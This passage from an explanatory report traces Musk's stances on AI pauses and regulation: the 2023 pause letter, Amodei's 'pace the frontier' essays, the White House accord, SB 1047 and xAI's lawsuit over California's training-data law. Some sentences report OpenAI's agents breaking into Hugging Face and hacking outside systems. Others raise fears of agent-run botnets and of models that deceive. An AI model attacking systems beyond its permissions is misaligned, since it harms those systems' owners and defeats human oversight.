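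A pause would not necessarily let Grok catch up, because Anthropic and OpenAI would keep the models they already have. The outcome would depend on the rules. If a law stopped only models more powerful than today's best, SpaceXAI could keep developing Grok until it matched them. If it stopped all training above a fixed amount of computation, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, the companies would stay roughly in their current order, with SpaceXAI behind.

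Musk also has a large financial reason to want the race to continue. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That comes to $15 billion a year, about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. During a pause, Anthropic would still need computers to serve its existing customers, but it would need fewer if it could not train new models. The user's theory also assumes that Musk had endorsed Ansari's pause, which he had not.

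These seven comments cannot show what X users in general thought, let alone Americans. The article does not explain how its editor chose them or how many others there were. Four of the seven attacked Ansari and three attacked Musk, which is weak evidence for a claim about "most" users. Even if the editor had picked the seven at random, four hostile to Ansari would be consistent with anywhere from about 18% to 90% of all replies being hostile to her.

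The editor almost certainly did not pick the comments at random, since journalists tend to choose ones that are short, funny or rude. The people who reply to Musk are also an unusual group. Many follow him because they like him, others reply to annoy him, and X ranks replies from paying subscribers higher. A proper survey would choose respondents regardless of whether they had anything to say, and would ask about each of Ansari's proposals separately.

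### How prison terms became part of the story

Ansari's post proposes no penalties. The threat of up to 20 years in prison comes from the Sanders and Casar bill, as the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office shows. Within about a day, though, people writing about her demand had described the prison terms as part of it.

Coin Bureau's opening sentence, which Mark reproduced, said Democrats "face a push" for a "day 1" ban with up to 20 years in prison for violators. This combined Ansari's phrase "day 1" with the prison term from the bill. The post went on to name the bill's sponsors, so readers could work out which part came from whom, but someone who stopped after the first sentence would think that Ansari had called for prison sentences.

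Coin Bureau wrote that Democrats "face a push", meaning that somebody is pressing them to act. Mark's own headline goes further, saying that Democrats "are pushing" for federal control of the AI industry, with prison time for people who violate the ban. It presents one representative's demand and a bill with two announced sponsors as the whole party's program.

Caiwen, on the other side of the Pacific, made a similar leap and included Musk's reply. According to its headline, Democrats want to push a ban on superintelligent AI, with 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Readers who see "It's a Brave New World" under that headline will naturally take it as a comment on an oppressive state. But Musk had reposted a single sentence from Ansari that didn't mention prison or dissolving companies. He may have known about the bill, which was six weeks old and had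 been widely covered, but his reply does not refer to it.

Caiwen did give one reason to connect Ansari with the penalties: it reported that she is a cosponsor of the "ASI Prohibition Act of 2026", which it treats as the Sanders and Casar bill, numbered S.5493 in the Senate and H.R.10538 in the House. It gave no source for this, and the name differs from the one the sponsors announced. The claim can easily be checked against Congress's official list of cosponsors. If she is listed, she has endorsed the prison terms along with the rest of the bill, and the headlines are fairer to her than her post alone would suggest.

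## The six-month pause Musk asked for in 2023

Ansari's first demand, a pause on advanced AI, closely resembles one in an open letter that Musk signed in March 2023. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. It is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. When the news broke a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By May 5, the letter had 27,565 signatures. Musk's name is fourth on its list of prominent signatories, after three computer science professors.

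Staff at the Future of Life Institute, not Musk, drafted the open letter calling for the pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says they had advice from experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk already had ties to the institute, having given it $10 million for safety research in 2015.

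### The terms of the letter

The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Companies could keep selling their existing models and train new ones up to GPT-4's level. The institute thought only "a very small pool of actors" could build anything more powerful, so the pause would have affected a handful of companies.

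Like the definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill, "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard for a developer to apply before training a model. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute, but did not propose a threshold. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so no other company could have known for certain whether its own training run exceeded it.

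The halt had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". The institute believed that the labs themselves would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors to continue. If each lab could check that the others had stopped, it could stop too without losing its place. That is a sensible answer, but the letter does not explain how anyone would check.

If the companies could not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". This is the most important sentence in the letter for judging Musk's reply to Ansari, because it means he had signed a call for a compulsory halt more than three years before she asked Congress for one.

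During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. A system that followed the protocols was meant to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. Six months was a short time to meet that standard, given the signatories' view that nobody, including the developers, could understand or reliably control the most powerful systems.

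They also wanted lawmakers to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. The institute conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped a pause would build political support for it.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming the work safely. The comparison is encouraging but somewhat generous to the AI labs, which had investors and were already selling products, while most of the biologists worked at universities and had little money at stake.

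### The letter compared with the 2026 proposals

Ansari's one-sentence post, as 凤凰网 and others quoted it, leaves out nearly everything the letter specified. The Sanders and Casar bill covers those details, with much stricter terms than the letter's, according to Stan and the sponsors' summary.

| | 2023 letter | Ansari's post | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | "Advanced AI", undefined | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
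| Length | At least six months | Not stated | No fixed length |
| Enforcer | The companies, or governments if the companies did not act quickly | Not stated | The federal government, with prison terms of up to 20 years |
| End condition | None beyond the six months | Not stated | A new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

The thresholds in the letter and the bill are closer than they look. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about twice the bill's limit. The letter would have let a company build its own equivalent of GPT-4 in 2023, but the bill would stop a company from using as much computation as OpenAI did to build one in 2027, four years after GPT-4's release.

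The two pauses differ more in how they end. The letter's pause would have ended after six months even if no one had written a safety protocol, so the labs could have waited it out and resumed as before, which the bill would not allow.

The letter also calls for regulation, Ansari's second demand, through "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI". The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and argued that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. But they did not propose outlawing superintelligence, her third demand, so Musk's signature is no evidence that he would accept a ban.

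### The founding of xAI

Musk already had an AI company when the letter came out. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business registry, shows that X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. The filing named Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages the Musk family's money, as secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.

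Some accounts reverse the order. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of The Verge's live blog from a 2026 trial, says Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company. That is almost certainly wrong. The letter cites a news article dated March 16, so unless Musk signed an early draft, his company was at least a week old when he signed.

By April 12, Business Insider had reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI. Engadget repeated the claim that they were for a generative AI project at Twitter (now X), which would train a model on the network's data. Data Center Dynamics put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter was the buyer. The purchase shows that Musk was investing in AI that spring, but not that the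 new company owned the chips.

Musk launched xAI publicly on July 12, less than four months after the date on the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, would advise the company. The center had warned of the dangers of AI.

The first version of Grok followed in early November. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* pointed out that Musk had technically kept to the letter's terms, because seven months had passed and xAI did not claim that Grok was better than GPT-4.

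### The charge that Musk wanted rivals to wait

Digital Trends reported that the GPU purchase had left some people wondering whether Musk signed the pause letter partly to slow development so that he could catch up more easily. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI ambitions for Twitter* (2023) argued that some of those calling for a pause seemed to be acting out of self-interest. X users were still accusing Musk of self-interest when he replied to Ansari in 2026.

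The letter's terms suited a newcomer. OpenAI would have had to stop work on anything better than GPT-4, while Musk, who had no model yet, could have trained one up to that level. He may also have had enough hardware to do it. The reports did not name the type of chip, but in roughly six months, 10,000 of the chips most AI companies were using in early 2023, each completing about 125 trillion useful operations a second, would have matched Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. The newest chips, at 400 trillion operations a second, would have taken about two months.

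Musk also did not disclose his interest. The letter describes him as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but does not mention X.AI, so readers could not consider the new company when they weighed his opinion.

But Musk had been warning about AI for years. In August 2017, while he was still on OpenAI's board, he wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". He could hardly have meant those warnings to help a company he founded in 2023. He may also have wanted everyone to stop, expected that they wouldn't, and started the company for that reason.

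A six-month pause would also have given Musk little time to catch up. The institute argued that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It meant other countries, but the same applies to a company that still had to hire engineers and install its chips. Still, the pause would have narrowed the gap.

Musk had a conflict of interest and did not disclose it. It is much less certain that this was why he signed, and he may well have both believed in the danger and noticed the advantage. In any case, he gave up very little by signing, because the pause would have stopped his competitors but not his own project. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he would accept a pause now, when SpaceXAI has large models of its own and Ansari's proposal could stop it from training better ones.

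### How Musk explained his signature

Musk said at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, on June 16, 2023, that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause. In the same sentence, he gave his reason for signing: "for the record I just want to say, 'I think we should pause'" (Fortune, 2023).

This helps him answer the charge of self-interest. If he expected his competitors to ignore the letter, he could not have been counting on it to delay them. However, he said so almost three months after the letter, when the labs were clearly carrying on, and nobody can check what he expected in March. His explanation also reduces the letter to little more than a statement of opinion, although it demanded immediate action, with a government moratorium as the fallback.

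He played the letter down further in the spring of 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying promises to keep it a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to techyes.

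That is true, but it does not answer Savitt's question. A non-binding letter can only work by persuading people, and many readers would have been less persuaded if they had known that one of its most famous signatories was starting a rival to OpenAI.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, saw a similar tension in the case. When Musk's lawyers wanted to raise the dangers of AI, she told them that their client, "despite these risks", was creating a company "in the exact same space", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to hold back a competitor and strengthen xAI. On May 18 the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict concerned a dispute about OpenAI's history, so it does not settle why Musk signed the letter.

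### What followed the letter

No leading laboratory paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticized the letter and said the company was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. The six months ended on September 22 without an agreement on shared safety protocols.

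Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian that September that many executives had privately wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race in which no company could stop alone. If he was right, the letter's first method, voluntary agreement, was never likely to work, and only the moratorium had much chance. But executives have an obvious reason to tell a campaigner that they would stop if they could.

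Bill Gates and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, criticized the pause. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He shared the signatories' fears but thought a pause made no sense, because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". The letter's call to include "all key actors" only partly answers this objection. Those actors would include Chinese labs, and one prominent signatory, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but an American moratorium would not have stopped labs in China.

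Hinton later moved closer to the signatories' position, and some of them went further than they had in 2023. In 2025 he and Bengio backed a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Unlike the six-month pause, that prohibition would have no set end date.

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders used the letter to argue for an earlier bill that would halt the construction of new AI data centers. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from his Senate office, quotes the letter's demand for a pause, including the sentence that calls on governments to step in. This appears to be the same bill that Musk, who had signed the letter, answered with "hmm".

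## Musk's support for a slowdown in September 2026

Musk publicly supported slower AI development again on September 12, 2026, less than eight weeks before he replied to Ansari. Dario Amodei had just published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Musk responded on X with "Dario is right". This is the strongest recent evidence that Musk might agree with some of what Ansari wants.

### A resignation, an essay and two endorsements

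On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, Amodei's company. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety, and of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

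Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

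Amodei published his essay four days later, on a Saturday. Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it within hours, but accounts differ on who was first. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Musk followed Altman, while *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the reverse. Brewster was writing that same day, which slightly favors the first account.

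Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Musk made no commitments. Headlines such as *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) treated the executives alike, although only Amodei and Altman had said what their companies would do.

### What Amodei proposed

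In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mainly argues that investing in safety is no longer enough by itself, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He says two things changed his mind.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps more in building the next. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

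Amodei's plan has three steps, of which Anthropic could take only the first on its own. The company immediately committed to that step, which is to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He suggested METR, an organization that tests AI models, as a possible source of evaluators.

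He paired the voluntary part of the plan with a request that governments require the other leading companies to do the same.

In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei admitted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. He was probably referring to antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can resemble a cartel.

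In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei warned that it would be hard to verify the other side's compliance. He did not insist on a strict order for the steps, so talks with China could begin before the companies had reached any agreement among themselves.

### Why this is neither a pause nor a ban

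Pacing, in Amodei's plan, means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm that the work is done. A company could follow the whole plan without ever stopping training, since he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Suppose a company wants to start training a successor to its best model in January 2027. Under Amodei's plan, it could proceed with evaluators on site, though it might have to spend several extra months on safety work. Under the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, it could not start if the training would reach the bill's computation threshold. The bill's ban on superintelligence, by itself, would allow the training as long as the resulting model was not superintelligent.

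Amodei did not name any level of ability that companies must never reach. The closest he came to a prohibition was saying that they should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". A company could still build superintelligence under his plan, but later and with more people checking its work.

Amodei also thought the six-month pause that Musk had supported in 2023 "made little sense back then" because researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought current models were far more useful to study, and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

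Musk probably did not mean that his own earlier appeal was a mistake, although "Dario is right" implies this if taken literally. The essay is about 3,900 words long, and he may have agreed with its main point without endorsing every paragraph. Or he may think that a pause was sensible in 2023 and pacing is sensible now.

Someone can agree with Amodei in September and reject most of Ansari's post in November without changing position, because her demands for a pause and a ban both go beyond what Amodei wanted. Only her call for regulation overlaps with his essay, and regulation is the part of the essay that fits worst with Musk's own proposal for AI safety.

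### What Musk said on the All-In Podcast

Musk described that proposal again on the All-In Podcast, in an episode with SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell that was online by September 14. *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, summarizes the episode. The summary is decent evidence of the subjects he raised, but not of his exact words.

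According to the summary, Musk talked about the significant risks of AI and said the major companies should test each other's models for safety and signs of deception. This is the "peer review" he had suggested in July. He compared it to the American film rating system.

Film ratings are a form of self-regulation. The studios' trade association set up the system in 1968, and the government does not run it. A rating doesn't stop anyone from making a film or limit how quickly studios can produce them. A board of parents, not other studios, rates the films, so the system is a bit closer to Amodei's independent evaluators than to Musk's peer review.

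The advantage of peer review is that engineers at a rival company know how these models fail and have good reason to look hard for faults. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon review them. Anthropic would be an awkward reviewer of Grok because it depends on SpaceX for some of its computing power.

The two plans also differ in timing. Amodei's evaluators would watch a model throughout training, whereas under Musk's July version, rivals would review it before release. A review just before release comes too late if a model is dangerous while its developers are still testing it, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

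Besides danger, Musk and Shotwell discussed putting supercomputers in orbit. They also described Terafab, a SpaceX research project in Austin meant to secure a supply of chips and help AI hardware grow. So Musk was planning for much more AI in the same week that he backed a slowdown. This does not contradict "Dario is right", since Amodei's company is also buying as much computing power as it can.

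### Trump's rejection

President Trump opposed the idea almost immediately. *Dario Is Right*, a blog post from September 17 (Grech, 2026), recounts that Trump first dismissed pacing as a gift to China promoted by unnamed "negative forces" while he was visiting Ireland. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one.

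This put Musk at odds with Trump, whose party he was funding to help it stay in power. Grech complained that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position since endorsing it. That is a little unfair to Musk, who had talked about the dangers of AI on the podcast. But Grech seems to be right that Musk had not defended the slowdown itself, since the summary describes him recommending peer review and does not mention any argument with Trump over the pace of development.

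### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for his AI company, SpaceXAI. Amodei also signed, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord appears to be the closest Musk came that month to making a concrete safety commitment for SpaceXAI.

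As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that sign should set up four layers of controls:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into computer systems they were not supposed to touch.
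- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer resembles Amodei's first step but is weaker. Occasional visits from an auditor could probably satisfy it, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators who work in the company continuously and see what employees see. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models, so Musk could comply with the accord without slowing down.

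The fourth layer would also be weaker at SpaceX than at most companies, because Musk controls the shareholder vote there and can in practice choose the directors who would oversee him. A committee of outsiders might still do some good by finding and documenting problems, but it could not easily overrule him.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that ignored them would break a public promise but no regulation. Musk's signature does not in itself show that SpaceXAI trains or tests Grok any differently.

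The signatories also interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu summarized Trump's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police, nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for on September 12.

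### Amodei's second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, almost four weeks after Musk's reply to Ansari. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

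Ansari had asked Congress for a pause, but Amodei thinks a pause is a bad idea even if Congress could enforce one. Musk's September endorsement cannot cover this later essay, though the first essay had already suggested a similar view.

On regulation, however, Amodei moved closer to her position. He outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the most advanced development more generally. The speed limits go well beyond the White House accord, because a company could be fully open with its auditors and still develop AI faster than the law allows.

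Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Amodei also announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which was a little progress on his third step.

Some readers thought Amodei was still too comfortable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because the case against a pause rests partly on the belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. If they can't, going more slowly might only postpone disaster.

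### Did the executives mean it?

Many people doubted that companies racing to build AI really wanted to slow down. The journalist Judd Legum raised this doubt in the title of his article *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, and Grech wrote in a subtitle that Musk lost nothing by saying "Dario is right".

Karpf (2026) gives the most useful version of the doubt in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he did not think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

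That argument holds even if every executive is sincere. A person can honestly fear AI and still be the wrong one to decide how fast to build it, particularly when their fortune depends on the decision. Basu noted that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the companies' good intentions offer little protection.

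The best reply to the charge of insincerity is that some people suffered losses because of what they said. Coxon gave up shares in a company about to go public. Amodei became what Basu called a "MAGA bogeyman" while his company needed the administration's goodwill, and a six-week delay is expensive when competitors are weeks or months behind. Anthropic also warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

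None of this evidence is about Musk. His motives are also harder to guess than Amodei's, because a slowdown could help SpaceXAI catch up but cost SpaceX some of the rent Anthropic pays it for computers. He was warning about AI before he had either interest, so at least some of the worry is probably real.

Musk's donations are better evidence than his posts of how strongly he supported a slowdown. Amodei's second step needs government support, which Trump had ruled out by September 14. Musk still kept funding Republican candidates, probably until the last weeks before the election.

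Musk's donations suggest that slowing AI down was not among his top priorities when he decided which party to support. They do not prove that "Dario is right" was insincere, because he may have had many other reasons to want a Republican Congress, and Trump would have kept the veto whichever party won.

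## AI laws Musk has backed and AI laws his company has fought

Musk has supported regulation, Ansari's second demand, for longer than he has supported her other two. He first asked for government oversight of AI in 2014, and ten years later he endorsed a California bill that would have applied to his own company. But since December 2025, that company has sued three states to stop them from enforcing AI laws.

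### Calls for oversight from 2014 to 2023

At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium in October 2014, Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, adding that in such stories the man who summons the demon is always sure he can control it. He was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international. He did not say what regulators would do, and his remarks did not lead to a new agency.

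He made a fuller argument in a July 2017 speech to US governors in Rhode Island. He said governments usually regulate an industry only after people get hurt and the public complains, and then take years to set up an agency over the industry's objections. He thought society could tolerate that delay with cars, aircraft or drugs, because each accident hurts only some people, but that a government that waited for AI to cause harm would act too late.

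That is a good argument if the first serious accident could be irreversible. It is much weaker for smaller harms. If a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, a legislature can still ban the practice and a court can award damages. Musk's reasoning therefore supports early rules on catastrophic risk but gives little reason for early rules on anything else.

Doug Ducey, then the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulator should first learn what AI companies were doing and then write rules.

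Musk spoke about AI regulation again in September 2023, six months after he signed the pause letter. Senator Chuck Schumer had invited him and other technology executives, including Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, to a closed forum with senators. "It's important for us to have a referee," Musk told reporters outside. Schumer said that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Congress did not pass a general AI safety law afterwards, probably because it is much easier to agree that government should have a role than to agree on the rules.

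That November, at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, Musk said the referee would be an independent body that watched the leading companies and warned the public if it saw something worrying. "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight," he said. A referee of this kind could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Musk had a specific bill to judge, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered very large models, which the final text defined as those that had cost more than $100 million to develop and passed a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. Quartz described the bill as covering models that met either condition.

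Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, who could have sued them.

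The bill was a fairly strict version of ordinary product regulation. It was not a pause or a ban, because it would not have stopped anyone from training a larger model. Musk also defended it as product regulation. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on August 26, 2024, but California "should probably pass" it. TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests* quotes his explanation that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as governments regulate "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public".

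Much of the industry opposed the bill, including OpenAI, which argued that such policy belonged at the federal level, Fortune (2024) reported. Opponents, who also included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Representative Ro Khanna, worried that the bill would hold back California's AI companies. Among researchers, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, according to Fortune.

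Developers who publish their models for anyone to download complained more specifically that they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. This made the duty possible to meet, but it also meant that a dangerous model could not be recalled after publication.

The endorsement is better evidence of Musk's views than his signature on the pause letter, because the bill could have burdened his own company. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill would have applied to xAI even if Musk carried out his pledge to leave California. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, which would have made xAI one of the first companies under the law. OpenAI, his main rival, would have had the same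 duties, so Musk was not giving it much of an advantage or gaining one himself.

California's Assembly passed the bill two days after Musk's post, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He was right that a small model can be dangerous, but his veto left the large ones without these rules too.

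### One chapter of the European code

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice is a voluntary guide to obeying it. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign get more certainty about what regulators will accept as compliance.

xAI announced on July 31, 2025 that it would sign only the safety chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it "supports AI safety". It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

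The safety chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. They have to look for large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and report serious incidents. The European Commission lists more than twenty companies as signatories of the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists xAI separately as having signed only the safety chapter.

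xAI gained less freedom from this than it might seem. The AI Act's own transparency and copyright rules still apply, and xAI has to show in some other way that it follows them. One of those rules obliges developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and xAI soon went to court over a similar rule in California.

### California's training-data law

Newsom signed that law, AB 2013, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

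xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It said that information about its datasets was "valuable precisely because" it was not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on January 16, its lawyers asked the court to block the law while the case continued. They made three constitutional arguments:

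- The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. A trade secret is property, and it is worth nothing once its owner has to publish it.
- The First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak, and a compulsory summary is compelled speech.
- The law is too vague, because it does not explain which datasets it covers or how detailed the summary must be.

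To support its first argument, xAI said that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily to find good sources that their rivals are not using. It said consumers care how a model performs and would do little with a list of datasets, while competitors could use the list as a "roadmap".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4. In passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might check whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. He also doubted that "dataset" was too vague for xAI to understand, since the company had used the word easily throughout its own complaint. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI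 would eventually win on free speech grounds.

The trade-secret argument is probably xAI's best, though the law requires less disclosure than the company suggests. Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges, which would not let a rival rebuild Grok. The names of little-known sources would be more useful to competitors, but xAI's most distinctive source is posts on X, which everyone in the industry already knows about. Anything xAI publishes for European regulators will also be available to readers in California.

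xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its lawyers called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Ivan Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, were working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that opposes the suit. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026. When outside groups filed their briefs in July, no court had blocked the law.

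### Colorado's AI Act

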